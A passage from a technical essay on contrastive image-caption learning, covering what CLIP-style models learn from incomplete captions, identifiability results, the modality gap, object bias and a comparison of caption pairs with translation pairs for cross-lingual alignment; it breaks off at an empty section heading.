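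Backgrounds can also help to predict captions, even if no caption ever mentions them. In real photographs, boats and the sea often appear together, so an encoder that can't reliably recognise small boats will predict the word "boat" better if it also detects the water. This benefit shrinks as the encoder gets better at recognising boats directly. In the example it is zero because the three properties are independent.

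The same argument applies to texts. A writer's choice between "a dog" and "one dog" carries no information about the image, so the text encoder can't lower the loss by representing it.

### Predicting the caption instead

A captioning model learns to write the text. If the caption consists of the tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{cap}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

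where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token, based on the image and the tokens so far. *ClipCap* (2021) trains on this objective, as *Show and Tell* did, and a translation system uses the same formula with the source sentence as $x$.

Adding up the logarithms gives $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the loss on the entire caption given the image. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. In the example, the loss on a caption is 5 bits without the image and 1 bit with it, so the image provides 4 bits of information about the caption, the same amount as in the contrastive loss. For the translation of a complete description, the loss falls from 7 bits to 0.

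If the background never changes the probability of any caption, it can't improve the prediction of any token, so the captioning loss doesn't reward representing the kitchen any more than CLIP's loss does. This holds even though the captioning model has to learn everything about the text, including phrasing unrelated to the image.

The two losses differ in how they reach this common ideal. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, point out that the first few tokens of a caption probably teach the image encoder most, since later ones are easier to guess from the words before them. After "a man riding a wave on a", a model hardly needs the photograph to predict "surfboard". They therefore also trained a version that, in 75% of the examples, had to predict all the tokens at once from the image alone. This makes every word depend on the image,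 but it adds no information about what the caption leaves out.

Tschannen and colleagues compared the contrastive and captioning losses on the same billion images with English alt text, matching model size and computation. The image encoders were about equally good at recognising objects. With ten labelled examples per class, the mixed captioning version reached 59.1% on ImageNet, a standard classification test, and the contrastive model reached 59.7%. The captioning encoder was better for answering questions about text inside images (62.2% against 56.5%). A likely reason is that a contrastive model can often pick the right caption from a batch without reading a sign in the photograph, whereas a captioning model must produce the sign's words when the caption includes them. When the researchers fitted a new text encoder to each image encoder, the contrastive one was slightly better at finding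 the right COCO caption (57.0% against 55.1%).

Such comparisons need matched data because changing the training data alone changes the representations, as *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes. That study also includes an objective without any text, in which the model predicts hidden patches of an image. The kitchen behind the dog fills many patches, so representing it helps the model make these predictions. The blind spot therefore comes from using captions as the only supervision, rather than from learning about images in general.

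### Which hidden factors a model can recover

The ideal score measures how much information a model can gain from a pair, but not how the model's embeddings arrange that information. Identifiability theorems partly address this arrangement. They assume that hidden factors, such as shape and colour, generate both members of each pair, and establish which of these factors a perfectly trained encoder would recover.

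Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, divide the hidden factors into three kinds:

- *Content* is identical in both members of a pair.
- *Style* influences both members, but may change at random between them.
- *Modality-specific factors* influence only one member, and are independent of everything in the other.

They assume that all factors are continuous quantities, and that each image or text comes from its factors through a smooth function that can be reversed. Every style factor must have some chance of changing, and the encoders must output exactly as many numbers as there are content factors. The theorem concerns a substitute for the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse:

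$$\text{average distance between } f(x) \text{ and } g(y) \text{ for true pairs} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(f(x)) + H(g(y))\right)$$

The first term pulls the two embeddings of a pair together. The entropy $H$ is larger when the embeddings spread out more evenly, which prevents both encoders from giving the same output for every input.

Any pair of smooth encoders that minimises this objective represents the content and nothing else. At the minimum, the two embeddings of every pair coincide. If the image embedding depended on an image-specific factor, such as camera noise, the text embedding could not vary with it, and the two would sometimes differ. A style factor would cause the same problem whenever it changed between the image and the text. The embeddings must also depend on all the content, because fewer factors could not spread them evenly over the space.

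Simulations with the actual contrastive loss gave the same result. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to predict each factor from the embeddings and measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for none. When the factors were independent, R² was 1.00 for content and 0.00 for both style and modality-specific factors. When style partly depended on content, the R² for style rose to 0.87, because content then predicts much of the style.

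In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapt the theorem to captions. They assume that an image contains every meaningful factor, while its text may omit some factors (*selection bias*) and may sometimes alter factors that it does mention (*perturbation bias*). In their example, the factors are shape, size and colour, and the image shows a large black cat. The text, "A cat that is red color", omits the size and alters the colour, so only the shape is reliable.

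Under assumptions much like those of Daunhawer and colleagues, they prove that the best encoders for the substitute objective depend only on factors that the text always includes and never alters. In the cat example, the only such factor is the shape. If the text names every factor correctly, the encoders can recover all of them. An accurate translation of a complete description would come close to meeting this condition.

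Cai and colleagues have since revised what "recover" means here. An earlier version of their paper concluded that each embedding corresponds to exactly one combination of the retained factors. The revised theorem guarantees this only locally, so two combinations that are far apart may have the same embedding. Similarly, the hour hand of a twelve-hour clock moves with every small change in the time and spends equal time at every position, but it points to the same place at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. Cai and colleagues' counterexample to the earlier conclusion is a smooth function that wraps a square over itself several times while keeping its output evenly distributed. It satisfies every condition that the older argument used, and it also undermines the last step of the proof by Daunhawer and colleagues. The conclusion that the encoders *exclude* certain factors is unaffected.

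### Experiments with omitted and altered factors

In one simulation by Cai and colleagues, the text omitted two of ten factors and had a 75% chance of altering each of two others. When the factors were independent, the image embeddings predicted the six intact ones with an R² of at least 0.96 and the other four with an R² of at most 0.01. When the factors were correlated, R² for the omitted and altered ones rose to between 0.57 and 0.68. So image embeddings can partly predict a property that the captions omit if it is correlated with something they include.

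They then used photographs of real objects with known colour, shape, size, camera height and background, and wrote the texts with templates. Factors that the text named correctly were generally easy to predict from the image embeddings, and omitted ones were not. In one test the text named only the colour. Giving the model two to four embedding dimensions instead of one made its colour predictions nearly perfect, but didn't help it predict the omitted factors, which were no use in lowering the training loss.

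The results were less clear-cut with computer-generated scenes in which an object's colour depended partly on its position. When the text gave only the shape, only the shape was predictable. Adding the horizontal position to the text made the colour partly predictable as well.

Cai and colleagues tested two versions of OpenCLIP, a large open reproduction of CLIP, trained on the LAION-400M collection of web images. They counted how often the collection's captions mention 146 concepts in 15 groups, and collected up to 200 Flickr photographs for each concept. An average colour appears in 2.16% of captions and an average object in 1.63%. Photographic post-processing, such as sepia toning, appears in 0.0118%, and the group of social stereotypes in 0.0003%. The models had to pick each photograph's concept from the names in its group. They did better on often-mentioned groups such as animals and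 objects than on rarely mentioned ones such as emotions and character traits.

This fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it. A dog is easier to recognise than an "immoral" person, whatever the captions contain, and people may not agree on who looks immoral. The percentages also count mentions across all captions, so a low figure may mean that the concept is rare in the images rather than that writers leave it out. The template experiments, where the researchers controlled the text, are much better evidence.

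In the simulations, omitting or altering certain factors improved classification on new data in which two of the factors had shifted. For example, a model that has never learned to rely on the background will be less affected when the background changes.

### Properties that captions mention only sometimes

Colour in the dog example doesn't fit the theorem of Cai and colleagues. They define selection bias as a fixed list of factors, so the text either always includes a factor or never does. They acknowledge that web captions often leave things out at random, and that their theory doesn't cover this.

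The closest case that it does cover is an altered factor. Suppose that writers always name a colour, but half the time pick it at random from the four. The caption then has the right colour with probability 5/8 and each wrong one with probability 1/8. Compared with the 1/4 that chance would give, the right colour is 2.5 times as likely and a wrong one half as likely. The ideal contrastive score is about 4.3 bits for a caption with the right object and colour, and 2 bits for one with the right object and a wrong colour. The pair shares about 3.45 bits, of which 0.45 concern the colour. (An honest omission half the time would leave a full bit, because a reader of "a dog" at least knows that the colour is missing.)

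Under the substitute objective, the embeddings do not encode the colour at all. This objective requires the two embeddings of every pair to be equal, and if they depended on colour, they would differ whenever the caption got it wrong. Ignoring the colour does not hurt performance on the objective, because the reliable factors are enough to spread the embeddings evenly. The theorem is about continuous factors, so the four colours are only an illustration, but the two objectives conflict over any unreliable clue, since using it helps with multiple-choice questions but prevents the paired embeddings from always being equal.

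Daunhawer and colleagues treat the substitute as a large-batch approximation of the contrastive loss that CLIP uses. In their revised paper, Cai and colleagues work out the limit of that loss for one choice of similarity and find different terms, including a squared distance where the substitute has an unsquared one. They conclude that the two objectives do not necessarily have the same minimisers. Their guarantees therefore apply to the substitute, and only experiments can show how far they hold for the real loss.

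Most of the experiments can't show whether a model discards information that the two halves of a pair only partly share, or keeps the shared part. In the simulations by Daunhawer and colleagues, style survived unchanged in a quarter of cases, but the embeddings had only as many dimensions as there were content factors, which left no room for style. In the template experiment with altered factors, Cai and colleagues replaced each affected word with a random one 90% of the time. For a background with three possible values, the simplest case, I calculate that the altered word keeps only about 0.014 of the original 1.58 bits of information about the background. A model that discarded the background would therefore have looked the same in this experiment as one that kept everything worth keeping.

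The most informative result comes from Daunhawer and colleagues, who generated pictures of objects such as teapots and cows, with texts that always gave the right shape and position. The colour name came from one of three randomly chosen palettes, so it matched the picture only loosely. Embeddings of three or four dimensions were enough to encode shape and position. Larger ones also encoded the object's colour, but still mostly discarded its rotation and the background colour, which the texts never mentioned. The ideal contrastive score predicts this result, although part of the effect arose because colour also depended on position in this dataset. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that without a limit on capacity, contrastive learning can encode any shared factor, reliable or not. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the ideal score is probably the better guide to what it learns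 from inconsistent captions.

### Why recovered factors need not be shared features

A model might recover shape and colour perfectly from its pairs and still have no feature for either. The theorems guarantee only that some function could extract the *block* of retained factors from the embedding, at least locally. For example, suppose shape and colour are the two coordinates of a disc, and each point is rotated around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The rotation loses no information and leaves the points as evenly spread as before, but it turns lines of constant colour into spirals, so no single direction in the embedding represents colour.

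Trained models often do better than this. In simulations, Cai and colleagues found that a linear predictor recovered the retained factors almost as well as a nonlinear one, though they leave open when this must happen. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves that individual factors, not just blocks, can be recovered in a setting where the modalities share only some factors. Such results usually don't determine the order of the factors, so colour could still be the second coordinate for images and the fifth for texts.

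Block recovery does not imply that the two encoders use the same directions, because its definition allows one function for images and another for texts. The distance term in the substitute objective forces the embeddings of a pair to be equal, but the contrastive loss does not. It depends only on scores, and very different arrangements of embeddings can have the same scores.

A small example has two concepts and two dimensions. In the first arrangement, the image and text for "dog" are both at (1, 0), and the image and text for "cat" are both at (0, 1). Each true pair has a dot product of 1, and each mismatched pair has a dot product of 0. In the second arrangement, the dog image is at (1, 0) and the dog text at (1, −1), while the cat image is at (1, 1) and the cat text at (0, 1). The four dot products are the same, but the image and text directions for each concept are 45 degrees apart,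 so the features are matched, whereas those in the first arrangement are shared. CLIP requires every vector to have length one, but adding one dimension that only images use and another that only texts use can equalise the lengths without affecting the comparison between pairs.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) applies the ideal score to a hypothetical world in which every event has an image and a text, each of which completely determines the event. Two contrastive models, one for each modality, would then learn the same pointwise mutual information between events, and therefore the same pattern of similarities. The paper acknowledges that the proof strictly holds only if neither modality loses information, and suggests that otherwise the information the inputs share limits how similar the representations can become. The captions in the dog example don't meet this condition,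 though complete descriptions would. Even when the condition holds, two models with identical similarities can differ by a rotation, so "dog" can have a different direction in each.

The same freedom exists for translation pairs. If English and German each had their own encoder, they could reach the ideal contrastive loss with 7 shared bits and no shared directions. Complete pairs give a model more concepts to connect, but the loss alone doesn't make it represent each concept in the same direction on both sides of the pair.

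## How the completeness of captions changes alignment

A contrastive model can rank the right caption first even if every caption lies far from its image, and in practice they do lie far apart. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP places image and text embeddings in completely separate regions of their shared space. They called this the modality gap, and also found it in models of videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Fuller captions should shrink the gap if it comes from what captions leave out. The cause could instead be the networks or the loss, in which case two encoders trained on translations could have a gap too.

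### Measuring the gap

Liang and colleagues measured the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. This distance can't exceed 2, because every embedding has length one. For CLIP on 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, it was 0.82. Another common measure is the accuracy of a linear classifier that tells image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means that the two sets overlap, and 100% means that a flat boundary separates them completely. The two measures can disagree, because a flat boundary can separate two sets of embeddings whose averages are almost the same.

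Neither measure checks whether an image is close to its own caption. If the text embeddings were a rotated copy of the image embeddings, the averages could coincide while every pair was far apart. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, therefore proposed a relative modality gap:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{P}{P+W}$$

Here $P$ is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and $W$ is the average distance between two different inputs of the same modality. The result is 0 if every image coincides with its caption and 0.5 if an image is as far from its own caption as from a typical other image.

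Image and text embeddings can share features even if there is a gap between them. If a model added one constant vector to every image embedding, the images would move away from the texts, but the direction from "cat" to "dog" could still be the same in both. A few dimensions account for most of the gap in CLIP, and Schrodi and colleagues found two that separate images from texts perfectly.

### Captions that name more or less

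Schrodi and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to test the effect of captions. Software altered each digit's thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. A full caption names the digit and all five attributes, as in "5-large-yellow-no swelling-fracture-thinning". Shorter captions name the digit and one to four attributes, as in "yellow-9" or "swelling-6". The researchers trained small CLIP models on each version of the captions, with the same pictures each time.

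The digits and attributes allow 1,680 combinations. If these are equally common, a full caption provides 10.7 bits of information about the picture, while a caption with one randomly chosen attribute provides about 4.8. As the captions named more attributes, the gap shrank and the models became more accurate. With full captions the gap closed, even though the two encoders had started far apart. Only the captions differed, so this is evidence that their completeness caused these changes.

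The gap closed with full captions even though they never describe the handwriting and so still contain less information than the pictures. The image encoder can ignore the handwriting because no caption mentions it, but it can't ignore colour, which some captions mention and others don't. Shortening the captions therefore removed information and also left the encoder unable to predict what they would contain. Captions that always named the digit and nothing else would separate these two effects, but every caption in this experiment had at least one attribute. The result with full captions suggests that unpredictable omissions matter more than consistent ones.

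Translations should be easier to align than image captions, partly because correct translations of a sentence differ mostly in wording. A text encoder can give them nearly the same embedding and lose little information about the source. Captions of the same image can also differ in which details they include. If the encoder gives "a dog" and "a brown dog" the same embedding, it loses a detail that helps identify the image.

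The researchers repeated the test with CC12M, a collection of about 12 million images with text from the web. They trained one CLIP model on the complete captions, one on a random half of each caption, and one on a random quarter, always keeping consecutive words. Cutting more of the captions again widened the gap and worsened retrieval. The digits are a cleaner test of completeness, because cutting a web caption also makes it less grammatical, and web captions contain facts that the image doesn't show.

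Across 98 finished models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap went with slightly better performance, but performance correlated more strongly with model size and embedding size. When they compared only models trained on the same data, the relationship between gap and performance reversed in seven of ten cases, though few of these correlations were statistically significant. These figures don't show whether closing the gap would improve a model.

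### Why uncertainty could separate images from texts

Schrodi and colleagues begin their explanation with the fact that an image encoder must produce an embedding without seeing the caption. A photograph of a brown dog might be captioned "a dog" or "a brown dog", and a different image embedding would be closest to each. The encoder has to compromise, so the embeddings of images and their captions can't all coincide. Training can still lower the loss by making mismatched pairs less similar. CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, so the model can do this by moving all the images away from all the texts.

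The last step is incomplete. Moving the images away also makes the true pairs less similar, and if every score falls by the same amount, the probabilities in the loss stay the same. A formula from Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, shows what does change. They describe the gap as one extra dimension, in which every image has the value $\gamma$ and every text has $-\gamma$:

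$$f(x) = \left(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,u,\ \gamma\right), \qquad g(y) = \left(\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v,\ -\gamma\right)$$

The vectors $u$ and $v$ have length one and contain everything that depends on the particular image or text. The similarity of the pair is then

$$f(x)\cdot g(y) = (1-\gamma^2)\,u\cdot v - \gamma^2$$

The final $-\gamma^2$ is the same for every pair, so it cancels. The factor $1-\gamma^2$ shrinks all the differences between scores, exactly as a higher temperature would, and makes the model less confident about every answer. If CLIP's whole gap of 0.82 were an offset of this kind, $\gamma$ would be 0.41, and the effect would be the same as raising the temperature by about a fifth.

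A model should be less confident when captions are incomplete. If many captions in a batch read "a dog", the best prediction for a photograph of a dog spreads its probability over all of them. When captions are complete enough that each fits only one image, the best prediction puts all its probability on the matching caption. Any gap between image and text embeddings makes that harder to achieve, so training penalizes the gap when captions are complete but not when they are vague.

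An experiment with temperature supports this account. Schrodi and colleagues took their CC12M model trained on full captions and continued training it on quarter captions, once with an adjustable temperature and once with a fixed one. Both runs reached about the same uncertainty in their answers, but the gap widened much more when the temperature was fixed. They suggest that changing the embeddings also lets a model adjust its confidence for each image separately, which a single temperature can't do. In a footnote, they say they don't claim that the gap itself causes the extra uncertainty, since other changes to the embeddings could produce both.

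The experiment shows only that a model can use the gap to express uncertainty. Schrodi and colleagues argue that it must, using a small example with two images and two texts on a circle. Each image occurs with its usual text two thirds of the time and with the other text one third. They searched the possible arrangements in steps of 6 degrees, and the best one had a gap, with each image 84 degrees from its usual text and 126 degrees from the other.

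However, an arrangement without a gap does equally well. The usual text is twice as likely as the other, so the ideal difference in score is log 2, or 0.693. At a temperature of 1, the arrangement with the gap gives cos 84° − cos 126° = 0.692. Placing each image exactly on its usual text, with the two pairs about 72.1 degrees apart, gives 0.693. The search did not find this arrangement because it included 72 degrees but not 72.1, and at 72 degrees the difference is 0.691, slightly further from the ideal than with the gap.

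An opposing counterexample has a similar problem. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) consider two images with the same caption and conclude that the loss is lowest when all three points coincide. But the loss is equally low whenever the caption is the same distance from both images, whatever that distance is. Neither example shows that incomplete captions require a gap or prevent one. When several arrangements have the same loss, the one that training reaches depends on where it starts and how it proceeds.

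### Starting points, temperature and the loss

A gap between image and text embeddings exists before training begins. Liang and colleagues showed that an encoder with random parameters maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image-recognition network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. Different random parameters produce a different cone, even from the same inputs, so the embeddings of two untrained encoders are almost always separated.

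To test how much the initial gap matters, they trained CLIP on COCO from two starting points. From an ordinary start, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings to lie close to the image embeddings, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting point therefore affects the final gap, but a large gap develops even when there is almost none at the start.

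Chowers and colleagues explain how an initial gap between images and texts can survive training. If the images form one tight cluster and the texts another, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them, until all the images have the same value in that direction and all the texts share another. The pulls and pushes in that direction can then cancel, so training aligns the other directions and leaves the gap in place. Their proof of this second stage assumes that each text receives as much total probability as each image does, a balance that simulations approached late in training.

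*Two Effects, One Trigger* seems to contradict this with a simulation of 1,000 pairs, in which the contrastive loss reduced the relative gap from 0.499 to 0.006. But random points spread over the same region would also give a starting value of about 0.5. The points were badly paired rather than in separate clusters, so the simulation doesn't test whether the loss can bring two clusters together. The digit models are better evidence, because their encoders did start apart and the gap still closed.

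Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that the gap disappears at the lowest possible loss, even if each modality is confined to a cone. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, where each modality uses only part of the available space. If images and texts lie in different flat subspaces, their embeddings can't fully coincide. Chowers and colleagues reply with simulations in which a gap survives without any collapse, and others in which embeddings that start out completely collapsed end up perfectly aligned. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the proof concerns the best possible solution and the simulations concern the solution that training reaches. The proof also assumes that the embeddings of a pair can coincide, which incomplete captions prevent.

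Temperature affects how quickly training can close the gap between images and texts. CLIP usually lowers its temperature as it improves, which makes its predictions more confident. Once it matches nearly every image to its caption, there is little loss left to reduce, so training does little more to close the gap. Yaras and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the gap can't shrink faster than in proportion to $1/(\log t)^2$, where $t$ is the training time. At that rate, going from 10,000 steps to 100 million would reduce the gap only to a quarter of its size. The proof assumes that every image already scores higher with its own caption than with any other, by a fixed margin. Before a model reaches that stage, mismatched pairs can widen the gap. Liang and colleagues found in a simulation that the loss kept images and texts apart only when some images lay closer to the wrong text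 and the temperature was low.

In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the difference in modality by training two image encoders on identical photographs. They also shifted the embeddings so that the two sets overlapped at the start. After training, a linear classifier could tell the two encoders' outputs apart perfectly, but the distance between their averages was only 0.06. They concluded that the contrastive loss creates the gap, which is true of the small gap in this experiment.

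Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical starting parameters and added a version in which the second encoder received a randomly cropped photograph half the time. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) also started two image encoders from identical parameters, but gave each a differently rotated, cropped and noisy version of the same handwritten digit. They repeated the training at 14 fixed temperatures.

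| Study | What the two encoders receive | Temperature | Distance before training | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrodi and colleagues | Identical photographs | Learned | 0 | 0.058 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Photographs, with one cropped half of the time | Learned | 0 | 0.265 |
| Mager and colleagues | Two altered versions of a digit | 0.01 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues | Two altered versions of a digit | 0.09 | 0 | 0.07 |
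| Liang and colleagues | Photographs and captions, initial gap removed | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Liang and colleagues | Photographs and captions | 0.01 | 1.19 | 1.30 |

Distances from different studies aren't strictly comparable, but each study changed one factor and held the others fixed. Cropping is the closest equivalent to an incomplete caption, because it removes part of the content unpredictably. With modality and starting parameters unchanged, cropping raised the distance more than fourfold and the relative gap from 0.006 to 0.149. The researchers measured both models on uncropped photographs, so the difference comes from what the encoders learned.

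Mager and colleagues attribute the gap in their experiment to the loss at low temperatures, and the temperature clearly matters. But their two versions of each digit differed unpredictably, so the experiment also had the kind of uncertainty that Schrodi and colleagues consider decisive. The two explanations are compatible. Imperfect pairs make some mistakes unavoidable, and at a low temperature the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A model can reduce this penalty by squeezing its scores closer together, which a gap helps it to do.

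Raising the temperature closes the gap but makes the model worse. When Mager and colleagues continued CLIP's training on COCO with a temperature that rose to 0.70, the distance was 0.02 instead of 0.88. The right caption came first for 49.7% of images, down from 75.8%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 51.9% to 15.5%. *Cross the Gap* (2025) also found that a temperature of 1 closed the gap and that higher temperatures reduced performance overall.

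Mager and colleagues got better results with a small change to the loss. They swapped the image and text embeddings in 1% of the pairs, so that the loss sometimes compared one image with another. Moving the images away from the texts could then no longer separate every mismatched pair. The distance fell to 0.12, retrieval stayed at 75.8%, and ImageNet accuracy rose to 54.0%. The captions were no more complete than before, so the distance doesn't show how much captions leave out.

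Closing the gap between image and caption embeddings after training may have little effect on retrieval. Chowers and colleagues prove that shifting all the captions along the gap leaves their ranking unchanged if the gap is perpendicular to the differences among captions. They found that this shift made models less sensitive to noise in the embeddings without reducing their accuracy. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single effect or remedy across tasks.

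### Why the models favour objects

Incomplete captions also influence which properties matter most in an embedding. Schrodi and colleagues measured how much more similar two images are when they show the same object than when they show different ones, then subtracted the same difference for attributes, such as colours. The result was positive for most of the 98 models, meaning that sharing an object made two images more similar than sharing an attribute did, which they call object bias.

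In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with text, the attribute words that researchers counted are more frequent than the object words. But the relevant measure is how likely a word is given the image, not how often it appears overall. Suppose that half of all photographs contain something red and 1% contain a giraffe. If writers mention the red thing a tenth of the time but always mention the giraffe, "red" appears in 5% of captions and "giraffe" in 1%. Yet the caption for a photograph of a giraffe next to a red car is much more likely to include "giraffe" than "red".

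Schrodi and colleagues used the digit pictures for a causal test. They trained five models, choosing a different property for each, such as colour or thickness. The captions for each model always named that property and one other chosen at random. Each model became biased towards the property that its captions always named.

In another version, every word was equally frequent overall. The word "large", for example, appeared in 10% of captions, as did the name of each digit. Since half of the digits were large, captions of large digits included "large" only one time in five but always named the digit. The models still favoured the digit, with a bias between 0.34 and 0.41 depending on the size of the embedding. When captions named every property, the bias fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. It didn't disappear, so something besides the captions must also favour digits. One possibility is that the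 digits' shapes are easier to tell apart than small changes in swelling or thickness.

The bias was stronger in image encoders than in text encoders. This makes sense because a text encoder's input shows which properties the caption mentions, while an image encoder's output has to work with any caption someone might write for the image.

Embeddings with an object bias can still contain attributes. The ideal contrastive score still rewards colour when captions mention it only sometimes. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that an encoder represents less predictable properties on a smaller scale or in fewer dimensions, so that leaving them out of a caption reduces similarity less. Across the 98 models, they found no clear relationship between object bias and accuracy at recognising attributes. Models that were better with objects tended to be better with attributes too. These correlations don't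 show what would happen if someone reduced the bias in a particular model.

### Longer captions and several captions

If unpredictable omissions make the representations of images and texts differ, fuller descriptions should make them more similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tests this with photographs that have very detailed descriptions. A language model shortened the descriptions to several lengths, and the researchers compared how vision models and language models arranged the same examples. The arrangements were more similar when the descriptions were longer. The models were already trained, so the test changed only the text the language models received. It shows that a detailed description gives a language model more of what a vision model already represents, but not that training on such descriptions would create shared features.

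Lengthening the training captions is a more direct approach, and developers can use a language model to write the extra text. But a generated caption may describe things that aren't in the picture. Schrodi and colleagues point out that their CC12M experiment avoids this problem, since the full captions are longer versions of the quarter captions and contain no invented details. However, the experiment only tested captions up to the length of ordinary web captions, not descriptions of several sentences.

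Removing poor captions is another option. Schrodi and colleagues compared models trained on CommonPool, a set of web images that researchers use to test ways of filtering data. In the largest version, the relative gap on COCO was 0.586 without filtering and 0.531 or 0.543 with it. The gap was smaller with every filter they examined. Filtering may have caused this, but the result doesn't prove that completeness did, because filters also remove wrong captions, change the mix of images and leave fewer pairs.

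A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better model. The CLIP-A models use larger encoders trained on reduced images and shortened texts. Schrodi and colleagues found that these models have larger gaps, as the researchers would expect from shorter captions, but still do better on common benchmarks.

Many datasets have several short captions for each image instead of one long one. In the earlier dog example, where captions name the colour half of the time and never the background, one caption shares an average of 4 bits with its image. If $k$ independent captions are joined into one text, the chance that at least one names the colour is $1 - 2^{-k}$, and the shared information is

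$$3 + 2\,(1 - 2^{-k}) \text{ bits}$$

Two captions give 4.5 bits and five give 4.94. The total can never exceed 5, because no caption supplies the 2 bits about the background. Combining captions therefore recovers details that only some writers leave out, but not those that all writers leave out. Combining them also makes the text more predictable from the image, since five captions together almost always include the colour.

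Standard training pairs the image with one caption at a time instead of joining the captions, so each pair still shares only 4 bits. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, studied what a model learns in this situation. Their example is a photograph with the captions "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". Both mention the boats and the car, but only the first mentions the colour and only the second mentions the street. An image embedding needs all four facts to work well for both captions, but the boats and the car alone may be enough to pick out either caption from a batch.

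Researchers tested whether models learn an easier solution when one is available by adding a meaningless identifier to each image and its captions. The rest of the data stayed the same, so a model could still learn about boats, colours and streets. They trained CLIP further on this data and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both learned mainly the identifiers and suppressed much of the other information in the captions. Two existing methods for discouraging such shortcuts improved the results, but models trained without identifiers still did better.

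The loss formula explains why the identifiers had such a strong effect. Choosing the right caption from a batch of 8,192 takes 13 bits of information. An identifier that is unique within the batch provides all 13, so once the model can read it, the colour of the car can't lower the loss further. The image and one caption still share the colour, but training no longer rewards the model for representing it.

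The experiment shows that an easy clue can cause a contrastive model to neglect the rest of a caption, but not how often this happens with ordinary data, where few captions contain anything as distinctive as an identifier. A photograph of a shop sign may come close if the caption includes the shop's name. Additional details in that caption would help only if other captions in the batch contained the same name, because the model would then need those details to tell the captions apart.

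## Training on caption pairs and on translation pairs compared directly

A fair comparison of caption pairs with translation pairs would train the same text encoder on each, with the same loss and about the same amount of data. Krasner, Lanuzo and Anastasopoulos (2025) came close to this in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment Through Contrastive Image-Caption Tuning*, where they investigated whether images could replace translations for languages with few translated texts.

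### One text encoder, two kinds of pair

Krasner and colleagues trained three versions of XLM-R, a text encoder that had already learned from unpaired text in many languages. They took 118,000 English captions from COCO and translated them into Spanish, Japanese and Hindi with Google Translate. The first version trained on translation pairs, which matched each English caption with its translation into one of these languages. The second trained on caption pairs, which matched each image with a caption in only one of the four languages, so the encoder never saw a caption next to its translation. The third trained on images with English captions only. All three used a contrastive loss like CLIP's.

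They tested retrieval on a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages. For each sentence, they picked the English sentence with the closest embedding and measured how often it was the right translation. They also tested natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a small classifier on English examples, without changing the encoder, and tested it in English and other languages.

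| Training pairs | Retrieval, all 203 languages | Retrieval, 92 languages XLM-R had seen | Retrieval, 111 other languages | Inference, average | Inference, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 50% |
| Images and English captions | 18.3% | 27.5% | 10.7% | 48% | 53% |
| Images and captions in four languages | 55.7% | 82.2% | 33.7% | 51.3% | 55% |
| English captions and their translations | 62.2% | 92.6% | 37.1% | 61.8% | 67% |

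Images with captions in four languages produced 89% of the improvement in retrieval that translations did, but only 42% of the improvement in inference.

The pairs covered only four languages, yet retrieval improved in nearly all the languages XLM-R was pretrained on. Training on English captions alone raised the score from 0.5% to 18.3%. XLM-R probably already represented much of the correspondence between languages, but in a form that didn't show up when embeddings were simply compared. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 118,000 captioned images could align languages from scratch.

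Quechua, which was not in XLM-R's pretraining data, was an exception in that training on images worked better than training on translations. Retrieval from Quechua reached 18.0% with images and 13.1% with translations, although neither training set included any Quechua. Adding Quechua captions to the image training set raised Quechua retrieval to 29.2% but lowered the average over all languages from 55.7% to 50.4%, possibly because the total number of pairs stayed the same and each of the other languages had fewer.

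The comparison favours translation pairs in some ways. Each translation pair contains two texts and each caption pair only one, so training on translations gave the encoder twice as much text. English was in every translation pair but only a quarter of the caption pairs, and the target in the retrieval test was always an English sentence. Retrieval between Spanish and Japanese, for example, might show a smaller difference.

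### How images can align languages that are never paired

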